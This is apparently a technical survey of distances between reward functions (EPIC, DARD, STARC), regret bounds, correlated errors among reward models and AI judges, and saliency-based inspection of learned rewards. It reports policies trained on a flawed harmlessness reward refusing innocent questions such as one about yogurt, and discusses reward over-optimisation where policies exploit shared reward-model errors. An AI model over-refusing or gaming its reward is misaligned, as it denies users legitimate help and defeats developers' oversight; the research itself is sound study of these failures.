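SRRD did better than EPIC and DARD but was still inaccurate when the researchers compared differently shaped samples of a reward function learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on a 15 × 15 grid. The SRRD distances were between 0.56 and 0.64, depending on the policy that collected the transitions, while EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. Even with every possible transition included, the SRRD distance was about 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.33 between two equivalent reward functions.

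SRRD's advantage also depends on the rewards differing mostly by potential shaping. When the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all three metrics did about as badly as no canonicalisation. Filling in missing rewards by linear regression helped when the rewards followed a simple formula, but it made the distances less accurate for more complicated reward functions, where the regression gave wrong values for unseen transitions, as a neural network can.

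Larger environments were used only in a classification test. The researchers produced reward functions for agents with different behaviour, then used each distance to identify the agent behind a reward function from the labels of its nearest neighbours. They tested four kinds of reward function in each of seven domains, including the video game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. On average, it led them by 3.8 and 3.6 percentage points respectively. In StarCraft II with the game's own score as the reward, for example, accuracy was 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. For the most complex domains, the researchers first had to group states and actions into a manageable number of categories. The test shows that SRRD is useful for telling agents apart, but did not measure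 whether a small distance leads to a good policy.

### The price of restricting the comparison

DARD and SRRD rely less on rewards that a network never learned or a dataset doesn't contain, but their results apply only to the environment that supplied the transitions. EPIC's distance of 0.690 for the regression model in Bouncing Balls is misleading for that task, because the model produced a good policy. The same distance would be a reasonable warning if the balls could jump from place to place, because the network's rewards for such jumps are arbitrary.

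Wulfe and colleagues accept the restriction because the dynamics of many physical systems change little between training and use. If the dynamics do change, for example because someone locks a door in the robot's building, a developer can compute DARD with a transition model of the new environment. The network may then receive unfamiliar inputs again, but its errors on them now matter because the policy will make those transitions.

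The regression model trained on random combinations of states had a small distance under both metrics, so a reward model can in principle be accurate on both possible and impossible transitions. But training it required correct rewards for impossible transitions, which the researchers could calculate because they had the ground-truth reward. People who compare recorded clips of an agent never see such transitions.

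## STARC: distances that bound regret from above and below

EPIC and DARD can both give a positive distance to two reward functions that order all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues fixed this with STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that ignore every difference that can't affect the ordering of policies in a given environment. Jenner, Skalse and Gleave had presented a forerunner, *A general framework for reward function distances*, at a workshop in 2022. They defined a class of distances that includes EPIC, and objected that EPIC and DARD were ad hoc and dealt with only some of the relevant changes to a reward function.

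### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

To compute a STARC distance, we first replace each reward function R with a canonical version c(R). Two reward functions must have the same canonical version exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. We then remove differences of scale by dividing c(R) by its size, measured with any norm, such as the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). Finally, we measure the distance between the two scaled reward functions, for example with the L2 norm.

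Shaping, S′-redistribution and scaling are the only changes that preserve the ordering of policies, so a STARC distance is zero if and only if two reward functions order all policies the same way.

Most of the work is in the canonicalisation. Skalse and colleagues give a formula for it called Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s,a,s′) = 𝔼[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average is over next states S′ drawn from the transition dynamics. V(s) is the average return, under R, of an agent that starts in s and follows some fixed policy. Any policy will do as long as it is the same for both reward functions, and Skalse and colleagues chose one that picks actions at random. The formula gives the advantage of action a, which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start.

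VAL removes S′-redistribution because R enters the formula only through averages over next states, which redistribution leaves unchanged. It also removes shaping with a potential Φ, which adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V by Φ in every state. The term −V(s) therefore rises by Φ(s) and γV(S′) falls by γΦ(S′), which cancels the addition to the reward.

The canonical version also keeps all the information that matters, because VAL only shapes R, using V as the potential, and then assigns each action's average reward to every next state. Two reward functions with the same canonical version can therefore differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.

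In the A, B and G example, suppose the fixed policy stays at B or goes to G with equal probability. Under the original reward, V is 0.818 at A, 0.909 at B and 0 at G. Under the shaped reward, V at B is −4.091 and the other two values are the same.

| Transition | VAL of the original reward | VAL of the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 − 0.818 + 0.818 = 0 | 4.5 − 0.818 − 3.682 = 0 |
| B → B | 0 − 0.909 + 0.818 = −0.091 | −0.5 + 4.091 − 3.682 = −0.091 |
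| B → G | 1 − 0.909 + 0 = 0.091 | −4 + 4.091 + 0 = 0.091 |
| G → G | 0 | 0 |

The agent's only real choice is at B, and the canonical rewards are zero everywhere else. Impossible transitions have no influence at all.

The robot choosing between three rooms illustrates the other two steps. Under the owner's rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the doors to A, B and C lead to returns of 20, 10 and 0. A robot that picks doors at random averages 10, so the canonical rewards for the three doors are 10, 0 and −10. The flawed reward model, which ranks C above B, has canonical rewards of 10, −10 and 0. Dividing each set by its L2 norm gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), which are an L2 distance of 1 apart. Halving this distance, so that the largest possible value is 1, gives 0.5, the same as EPIC with equal weight on the three rooms.

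For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, VAL subtracts the average score of the fixed policy's responses to that prompt.

Skalse and colleagues also describe a *minimal* canonicalisation, which picks the equivalent reward function with the smallest norm. It gives tighter bounds on regret and is convenient in proofs, but they found that it required too much computation to use in their experiments.

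### Soundness and completeness

Suppose R₁ is the ground-truth reward and R₂ the learned one, with average returns J₁ and J₂. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂).

The left side is the ground-truth return lost by switching from π₁ to a policy π₂ whose return under the learned reward is at least as high. The bracket is the range of ground-truth returns that policies can achieve. A small distance therefore guarantees that no such switch loses more than a small share of that range.

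A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for all reward functions, at least one pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂).

Because the distance is complete, a large value guarantees that optimising the learned reward could go badly. Soundness means that a small value rules this out.

This is a stricter notion of regret than the loss between two optimal policies. In the robot's building, the best policy for the flawed reward model goes to A and loses nothing. But a policy that picks A or B with equal probability and a policy that goes to C both return 10 under the reward model, while under the owner's rewards the first returns 15 and the second returns 0. Switching from the first to the second would therefore lose the owner 15 out of a range of 20 without lowering the return under the reward model. Training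 that stops before it reaches the best policy could make such a switch.

Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent can reach every state. To prove soundness, they first showed that if two normalised rewards differ by at most δ on any transition, the returns of any policy differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). So if switching policies doesn't lower the return under one normalised reward, it lowers the return under the other by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Undoing the normalisation multiplies this bound by the size of c(R₁), which is at most a constant times the range of returns.

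The proof of completeness is geometric. The discounted frequencies with which a policy makes each transition can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. The policy's return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function defines a direction in which returns rise fastest. If the directions for R₁ and R₂ differ, we can move between policies at right angles to the R₂ direction, so that J₂ stays the same while J₁ falls. The larger the angle, the faster J₁ falls. Every STARC distance measures this angle, up to constants.

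### What the uniqueness result leaves open

Any two distances d₁ and d₂ that are both sound and complete are *bilipschitz equivalent*, meaning that there are positive constants l and u such that

l × d₁(R₁,R₂) ≤ d₂(R₁,R₂) ≤ u × d₁(R₁,R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC distances are essentially unique, and that nobody can improve on them without giving up one of the two guarantees.

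If two distances are bilipschitz equivalent, the same pairs are at distance zero under both, and if one distance shrinks towards zero, so does the other. But they may rank two reward models differently by how close they are to the ground truth. The theorem also sets no limit on the constants, which depend on the environment.

Suppose a robot starts in an office 999 times out of 1,000 and in a storeroom otherwise. In either room it presses a green or a red button, which ends the run. The owner's reward in both rooms is 1 for green and −1 for red. A reward model that gives the correct rewards in the office but reverses them in the storeroom is at a distance of 0.71 from the owner's reward, using VAL, L2 norms and the halved scale. Yet no change of policy that the model favours can lower the true return by more than 0.2% of its range, because the robot is so rarely in the storeroom.

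Now suppose the owner's rewards in the storeroom are 100 and −100, and another reward model gets these right but swaps the rewards in the office. The distance is only 0.01, but this reward model scores the owner's worst policy higher than the owner's best.

In this environment, U is at least 100 and L is at most 0.003. The distance has both guarantees, but it is misleading about which reward model is more dangerous. A different norm could give the storeroom less weight and still produce a STARC distance. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't determine which norm to use in practice. For a language model, a norm that counts every possible response equally would mostly measure the scores given to gibberish.

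### Why EPIC is not sound

Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret for EPIC, but it scales with ‖R₁‖₂, the size of the ground-truth rewards, rather than with the range of achievable returns. The rewards can be very large even when that range is small.

In the A, B and G example, suppose the ground-truth reward gives 1 for entering G and the learned one gives −1. Both also give 100 for the impossible move from G back to A. An agent trained on the learned reward stays at B forever and earns a ground-truth return of 0, the lowest possible, when it could have earned 0.9, the highest. The EPIC distance, with equal weight on all pairs of states, is only 0.009, because the shared reward of 100 dominates the correlation. If the shared reward is 1,000, the distance falls to 0.0009, but the agent's loss stays the same. The halved STARC distance is 1, the maximum, in both cases.

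This doesn't contradict the bound for EPIC. When the shared reward grows tenfold, ‖R₁‖₂ grows tenfold too, so the bound stays at about 445, which is too loose to be useful for judging a loss of 0.9.

The example uses impossible transitions for simplicity, but it doesn't need them. In the slippery hallway, where trying door A leads to room A 80% of the time and to room B otherwise, two opposite reward functions could both add −100 for ending up in A and 400 for ending up in B. These additions average zero for every policy, but they make the two functions look alike.

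A reward function for 32 states and 4 actions consists of 4,096 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Removing shaping, as EPIC does, leaves 4,064 independent numbers. Removing S′-redistribution as well leaves 96. In any one environment, the 3,968 numbers removed in this second step don't affect the ordering of policies, but they do affect the EPIC distance.

EPIC isn't complete either. It gives a positive distance to the earlier pair of reward functions with swapped values of 1 and 0.5, even though the two functions order policies identically in every environment.

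However, Gleave and colleagues deliberately made EPIC independent of the transition dynamics. If someone opened a door from G to A, agents trained on either reward function in the example would keep circling through A, B and G to collect the 100, so the distance of 0.009 describes that environment well. Skalse and colleagues extended the upper bound for EPIC to all pairs of policies, with one constant for all transition dynamics. A STARC distance has no such guarantee and needs recomputing whenever the dynamics change.

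Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful limitation. VAL requires only samples of transitions, not a formula for the dynamics, and a developer who knows where the agent will be used can take samples from that environment. EPIC is better suited to a reward function that has to work in environments nobody has specified yet, although its bound may be very loose in any particular one.

### A test in random environments

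Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing reward functions, most of which combined a canonicalisation, a norm for rescaling the rewards and a norm for measuring the distance between them. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each one they drew pairs of random reward functions and created 16 intermediate steps between them, so that some comparisons involved similar rewards. This gave 49,152 comparisons. They then calculated how closely each distance correlated with regret. They measured regret as the return lost by following the best policy for one reward function when the other was the ground truth, as a share of the range of returns.

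The table shows correlations for five canonicalisations. A weighted norm weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions have no effect. "VAL, shaping only" leaves out the averaging over next states, so it doesn't give a STARC distance.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norms | Weighted L2 norms | Best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
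| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| VAL, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With L2 norms, VAL is clearly better correlated with regret than EPIC and DARD are. A straight-line fit accounts for 73% of the variation in regret with VAL, compared with 61% with EPIC. Using L1 norms for both steps raises VAL's correlation to 0.873, or 76% of the variation. VAL also beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms.

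But the test environments favoured VAL. The researchers assigned an independent random reward to every combination of state, action and next state, and made about 84% of those combinations practically impossible. EPIC weights possible and impossible combinations equally, so most of its input was noise. Weighted norms, which ignore this noise in the final comparison, close more than half of the gap between EPIC and VAL. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't a STARC distance. Hand-written or learned rewards usually vary less erratically with the next state, so VAL's advantage may be smaller with them.

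With normalisation, VAL depended less on the choice of norm than the other methods did, and its correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. These distances are all bilipschitz equivalent, so the theory allows at least this much variation in correlation. Without normalisation, no version of VAL had a correlation above 0.171. EPIC's canonicalisation did even worse with some badly matched norms, with correlations as low as 0.052.

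The test measured regret only between optimal policies, while the theorems cover all pairs of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe their results as indicative but not conclusive about which STARC distance works best.

Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal. They also object that VAL needs V, which takes much more computation than the sample averages in EPIC and DARD, and they left VAL out of their own comparisons. Skalse and colleagues, by contrast, say STARC distances take little computation. Estimating V takes less computation than the rollout method because the policy stays fixed. In a large environment, however, it requires training a neural network for each reward function, and errors in that network affect the distance.

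### The Reacher test

These errors were large when Skalse and colleagues tried VAL in Reacher, the simulated robot arm that Wulfe and colleagues also used. The ground-truth reward depends on the distance from the fingertip to a target, with a penalty for large actions. Skalse and colleagues compared it with four other hand-written rewards, using a neural network to estimate V and randomly sampled transitions to estimate the L2 norms. They didn't halve the distances, so the scale runs from 0 to 2, and two unrelated reward functions should be about 1.41 apart.

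| Reward function | Expected relation to the ground truth | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth with random shaping | equivalent (0) | 0.90 |
| Ground truth with a second, less important target | similar | 1.26 |
| Random | unrelated (about 1.41) | 1.38 |
| Negative of the ground truth | opposite (2) | 1.71 |

The estimates rank the reward functions correctly, but the distances themselves are wrong. A reward function equivalent to the ground truth should be at distance 0, but its estimated distance was 0.90, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.60. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always increases the estimate because the estimation adds up absolute values. That can't be the whole explanation, since the estimate for the opposite reward function was too low. Errors in V that differ from one reward function to another would explain both results, because independent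 noise moves the correlation between any two functions closer to 0 and so pulls all the distances towards 1.41.

Skalse and colleagues say that this is not a fundamental problem for ranking reward functions. It is a serious problem for the regret bound, however, because the bound requires the actual distance. A developer who saw only an estimate of 0.90 couldn't tell whether the reward model was perfect or badly flawed. The reward functions in this test were also very different, so it is unclear whether the ranking would still be accurate for similar ones.

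### Theoretical results that use STARC distances

Researchers have since used STARC distances mainly in proofs, where they can calculate the distance exactly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied over-optimisation using a STARC distance, the angle between two reward functions after projecting out everything that doesn't affect the ordering of policies. They drew random pairs of reward functions in small environments such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. The first of each pair was the ground truth, and they mixed in the second in varying proportions to create imperfect versions of it. They then optimised policies on these versions with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the ground-truth return ended below its earlier peak.

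They also derived a rule for when to stop training. Suppose a developer knows that the learned reward is within an angle θ of the ground truth. If the policy moves in a direction less than 90° − θ from the learned reward's direction, it is also moving less than 90° from the ground truth's, so the ground-truth return goes up. Stopping before the policy's direction reaches that limit provably avoids over-optimisation. However, training may stop while further progress is still possible, and the method needs a trustworthy upper bound on the angle between the two rewards.

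STARC distances can also measure how badly inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong when its assumptions about the demonstrator are slightly wrong. Earlier analyses either used the L2 distance or checked only whether two reward functions were equivalent, a check that treats tiny and disastrous errors alike. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* instead uses a STARC distance with the minimal canonicalisation, which ranges from 0 to 1. It proves that if an algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition dynamics, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two canonicalised rewards.

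Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. When ε is tiny, actions differ very little in value under either εR or −εR, so the error-prone demonstrator that many algorithms assume acts almost at random in both cases. The distance between these two rewards is 1, the maximum, but a small error in recording the demonstrator's behaviour is enough for an algorithm to mistake one for the other. Requiring all reward functions to have the same L2 norm doesn't help, because adding enough shaping can bring both up to that norm without changing the behaviour.

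Skalse and Abate later combined these results with their work on partial identifiability. To analyze wrong assumptions about the demonstrator, they used STARC distances in one part and, in another, considered only whether the learned reward was equivalent to the ground truth. They showed that the standard algorithms lack a worst-case guarantee, which doesn't mean that the algorithms usually fail. The results also depend on how strict STARC distances are, since even a disagreement about two policies that no one would use counts as an error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a less strict distance, such as one that compared only the best policies, might allow weaker but still useful guarantees.

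## Using a distance when the true reward is unknown

A distance compares two reward functions, and in nearly all the experiments so far, one of them was a ground-truth reward that the researchers already had. Outside benchmarks there is usually no such reward, so Michaud and colleagues object that EPIC alone reveals little about how accurate a learned reward function is in the real world. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* similarly argues that EPIC may help to compare learned reward functions and group similar ones, but not to tell whether any of them is correct. Adam Gleave, the lead author of the EPIC paper, co-wrote both critiques.

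Gleave and colleagues had already suggested three ways to evaluate learned reward functions when the true one is unknown. A developer can compare them with a stand-in for the true reward, look for clusters among many of them, or inspect one member of a cluster and apply the findings to the rest.

### Comparing with a stand-in

Sometimes the true reward is available but expensive to query, for example because an expert has to judge every transition. A developer can then query it a limited number of times, build a proxy reward function P from the answers, and compare every learned reward function with P. EPIC distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so

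D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, P) + D(P, true).

If both distances on the right are 0.1, the learned reward function is at most 0.2 from the true one, so their correlation is at least 0.92. The developer has to build the proxy only once, so this method suits benchmarks that many people will use.

If the proxy is at distance 0.1 from the true reward, even a perfect learned reward function can't be shown to be closer than 0.1. The developer also has to know how good the proxy is. They can find out if they can make fresh queries to the true reward, but Gleave and colleagues also suggest training a proxy on a large set of human judgements. Such a proxy is usually checked by its held-out accuracy, which the distance was supposed to replace.

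A proxy can also share the faults of the models it is used to evaluate. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies on small reward models. They evaluated the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did. The researchers concluded that a judge trained on the same preference data can overestimate a policy's quality.

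### When a cluster is misleading

The second suggestion, which needs no reference reward, is to train many reward functions with different methods or data, measure the distances between them, and look for clusters. Gleave and colleagues argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar result. This argument is sound if the methods make independent mistakes, which rarely coincide.

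Suppose each reward model's score is the sum of the true reward, an error shared by all the models, and an independent error, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.1 respectively. Any two models then have a correlation of 0.95 and a distance of 0.15, ignoring shaping, but each is 0.39 from the true reward. If there is instead no shared error and the independent errors have a variance of 1.1, each model is still 0.39 from the true reward, but any two are 0.51 apart. The models in this second group are just as good individually, and the group is more useful because averaging many of its scores would cancel most of the errors. Averaging the first group's scores would leave the shared error in place.

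Distances between pairs of reward models also can't show how often all the models in a group are wrong at once. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a proof of this for pairwise correlations. For example, suppose each of three reward models misjudges 10% of responses and each pair is wrong together on 1%, as independent models would be. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of responses, compared with 0.1% if they were fully independent. A policy optimised on the three models' average score will tend to find the responses that all three overrate.

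When the data leave many reward functions equally plausible, Lazzati and Metelli offer a worst-case approach, which chooses the reward function whose largest distance to any candidate is smallest. This central reward function doesn't have to fit the data itself. Unlike voting, the approach doesn't depend on how many algorithms happened to produce similar answers, but it requires describing the whole set of candidates.

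### Evidence that reward models share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much shared pretraining matters. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of training text. They made five reward models from each pretrained model, again changing only the seed. For each task and model size, the 25 reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy.

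The reward models disagreed more about responses chosen by best-of-n sampling. In a summarisation task, when the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score from the model that picked rose by 2.21. The gain was 89% as large when scored by other models from the same pretrained copy, and 76% as large when scored by models from other copies. When two models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained copy and 40% if they did not.

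Some errors were common to most or all of the models. Training policies on the average score of five separately pretrained models doubled the length of summaries and raised the share of conversational answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training on a single model's score also made summaries much longer, and three of the five conversational reward models raised the share of lists to about 50%. Models that share such mistakes can cluster together. Averaging still helped overall. When scored by the larger reward model, summaries chosen using the average of five separately pretrained models beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 85% for summaries chosen using a single model.

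Differences between base models also remain after training on human preferences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten public reward models ranked one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the rankings differed. Two of the models shared a developer and preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma ranked "Love" highest and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest. The difference remained when Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma base models with identical data and settings. Six of the ten public models were built on Llama and four on Gemma, so if they clustered by base model, the Llama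 cluster would be larger only because the sample happened to include more Llama models.

Language models that answer questions or act as judges provide more evidence. They aren't reward models in the narrow sense, but developers build reward models from similar networks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined up to 349 models on multiple-choice questions and similar tasks. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors.

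Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss of information. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, in the sense of how precisely they estimate an average. Their ten judges came from five small models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an average accuracy of 92% but an error correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8.

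Using different developers' models was therefore not enough to make the errors independent. Judges from the same model family had more correlated errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but slightly less correlated errors on another. The errors of strong and weak judges were only weakly correlated (0.07), and adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest alone, so adding models with less correlated errors helps only if those models are good enough.

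### Inspecting one member of a cluster

Gleave and colleagues' third suggestion is to study one reward model closely and use the regret bound to draw conclusions about models near it. If inspection showed that the model was close to the true reward, the triangle inequality would limit how far the nearby models could be from the true reward. However, inspection usually produces findings such as "this model gives lists higher reward", which don't translate into a distance.

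Even when the distance between two reward functions is zero, findings about particular rewards in one may not carry over to the other. In the A, B and G example, rewards of 1 and −4 for reaching the goal are equivalent. Conclusions about behaviour do carry over, but only for behaviour that the coverage distribution includes. Mirage was very close to the ground truth on most of the coverage distributions tested, so finding no problems when inspecting the ground truth would have been no reason to trust Mirage.

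### The one-step case

The distances become much simpler for a language model that gives one response to each prompt. The prompt x is the state, the complete response y is the action, and the run ends when the response ends. Shaping then only subtracts an offset Φ(x) for each prompt, as explained earlier.

Preference data leave the same offset undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models, so they first added a penalty that pulled the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Without this penalty, the median or minimum score across models would have been meaningless. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that such an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when the training objective includes a bonus for varied output.

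In EPIC's canonical form, the terms multiplied by γ are now the same for every prompt and response, so they have no effect on a correlation. The rest is

c(x,y) = r(x,y) − 𝔼[r(x,Y)],

where Y is a random response to x. EPIC in its original form would draw Y without regard to the prompt, and so might answer a tax question with a pancake recipe. If Y instead comes from a fixed policy's responses to x, the formula is the same as VAL, the canonicalisation used for STARC distances. For two reward models with centred scores c₁ and c₂, the correlation is

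ρ = 𝔼[c₁c₂] / √(𝔼[c₁²] 𝔼[c₂²]),

averaged over prompts and over responses from the same policy. As in EPIC, the distance D is the Pearson distance for this ρ.

Centring can reverse the result, as in this example with two prompts and three responses to each.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for prompt 1 | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Scores for prompt 2 | −3, −2, −1 | −1, −2, −3 |
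| Centred scores, either prompt | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |

The raw scores have a correlation of 0.92 because both models give higher scores to the first prompt. But the models rank the responses to each prompt in opposite orders, and the centred scores have a correlation of −1 and the maximum distance of 1.

Replacing each centred score with the margin r(x,y) − r(x,y′) between two independently drawn responses gives the same ρ, because the numerator and denominator both double. A developer therefore needs only two responses per prompt and no human labels. The distance depends on the relative sizes of these margins as well as their signs, whereas held-out accuracy depends only on the signs. It ignores overall scale, so a reward model is at distance zero from a copy whose scores are all a hundred times smaller, even though policy-gradient training would be much slower with the copy.

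A version of the regret bound also follows. Best-of-n sampling makes any response at most n times as likely as before. By the argument behind EPIC's bound, choosing with the learned reward instead of the ground truth then loses at most

4√n σD,

where σ is the root mean square of the centred ground-truth scores. With n = 16 and D = 0.1, this is 1.6σ, nearly all of the 1.8σ that best-of-16 gains when scores are normally distributed. If the two models' scores were jointly normal, the actual loss would be only about 0.04σ. The bound has to allow for the possibility that the models disagree mainly about the responses that best-of-n selects.

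Policy training can raise the probability of a response by far more than a factor of 16, so a distance measured on the starting policy's responses guarantees very little. Every 2,000 steps of training, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the two models came from different pretrained copies. The choice of responses therefore matters as much for a distance as it does for a test set. But fresh responses need no labels when measuring a distance, so a developer can measure it again throughout training.

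### Measurements on language reward models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compute an EPIC, DARD or STARC distance between reward models for text. The closest is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which rewards agents for reaching a described goal using CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a description. The paper computes the EPIC distance between CLIP's rewards and a known ground truth. Because these rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, the distance depends on the plain correlation between them.

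*ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a related measure for preference models, the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the reward gaps between responses. The measure ignores which response is better, so the two models in the table above would agree perfectly. It also requires the true values, so it has the same problem when the true reward is unknown. The rank comparisons by Eisenstein and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues need no ground truth, but they have no regret bound.

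### Disagreement as a warning

Even without a distance, a second reward model can expose a fault in the first. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026), Lee, Cho and Park trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", using a separate reward model for each quality. They then scored the model's responses again with reward models that had not been used in training.

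On one dataset, policies set to give most weight to harmlessness refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. The fault affected every training method in the comparison. It didn't appear on a second dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was the right response, so a distance computed only on those prompts would not have detected it.

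The disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong, but a person who reads the refusal can tell, so disagreement is a good way to choose which responses people should check. Disagreement is only informative if the two models are supposed to measure the same thing. Lee and colleagues' harmlessness and helpfulness models ordered pairs of responses the same way only 26% of the time, mostly because the two goals conflict.

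The faulty reward model was small and based on GPT-2. The refusals came from policies that had already been trained, so comparing it with the second reward model explained the fault too late to prevent it. Scoring a batch of best-of-n samples with both models before training the policies might have revealed the same disagreement with much less compute.

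## Saliency maps, altered inputs and simplification in small environments

A developer who has one reward model and no true reward can still examine how the model arrives at its scores. Most interpretability research on reinforcement learning has examined policies, but Michaud and colleagues argue for examining the reward function because a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. In an example they borrow from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport, and the visitor can't predict the turns but can predict where the car will end up. They expect this difference in complexity to grow, since AI systems are becoming more capable while human goals stay about as complicated as they were.

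The argument assumes that a learned reward function is about as simple as the goal behind it, but it may not be. A network that scores camera images also has to locate the objects in them. Shaping can add complexity too. If the potential Φ(s) is the highest return achievable from s, the average shaped reward is zero for the best action in every state and negative for any worse action. Such a reward function shows which action is best in every state, so it is as complicated as the best policy.

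Inspection is meant to catch reward functions that depend on something merely correlated with the goal. In another example from Michaud and colleagues, a reward model learns from human driving that braking is good when the dashboard brake indicator is lit. The indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, but it isn't the reason for braking.

### Three ways to probe a reward function

*Gradient saliency* takes the derivative of the reward with respect to each number in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. Plotting the sizes of these derivatives as a heat map shows which pixels the reward is most sensitive to. The map shows only the effects of small changes to the input. If a reward jumps from 0 to 1 when a distance falls below a threshold, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, even though the distance alone determines the reward.

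An *occlusion map* shows how much the reward changes when each region of an image is blurred in turn. Blurring removes information about exactly where things are, so this method suits large images in which the relevant objects cover many pixels.

The third method is to construct counterfactual inputs by hand, altering one thing to see whether the reward changes. This takes more work, and the developer needs an idea of what to alter. Michaud and colleagues therefore used saliency maps to form hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them. They also tried four more elaborate saliency methods, including Shapley values, which performed poorly.

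### A reward for the absence of a goal

Michaud and colleagues first studied a gridworld called CoinFlipGoal. A goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner of an 11 × 11 image, and the agent earns 1 for moving onto it and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model by regression on the correct rewards for an expert's transitions, which should be easier than learning from noisy human judgements.

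The true rule locates the goal block in the image before the move, s, and checks whether the agent covers it in the image after the move, s′. The saliency maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on s′. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible in s′ and 1 if none is. The two rules agree in CoinFlipGoal because the block disappears exactly when the agent covers it, so the researchers used three counterfactual inputs to tell the rules apart.

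| Altered input | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent moves onto one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks added | 1 | negative |

A test set of ordinary transitions from this environment could not have exposed the fault, because both rules give the right answer on all of them.

The researchers then built TwoGoals, an environment with a goal block in both corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal and 0 otherwise, while the learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Yet in both TwoGoals and CoinFlipGoal, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. Covering a block still raised the learned reward, which gave the agent a reason to go there.

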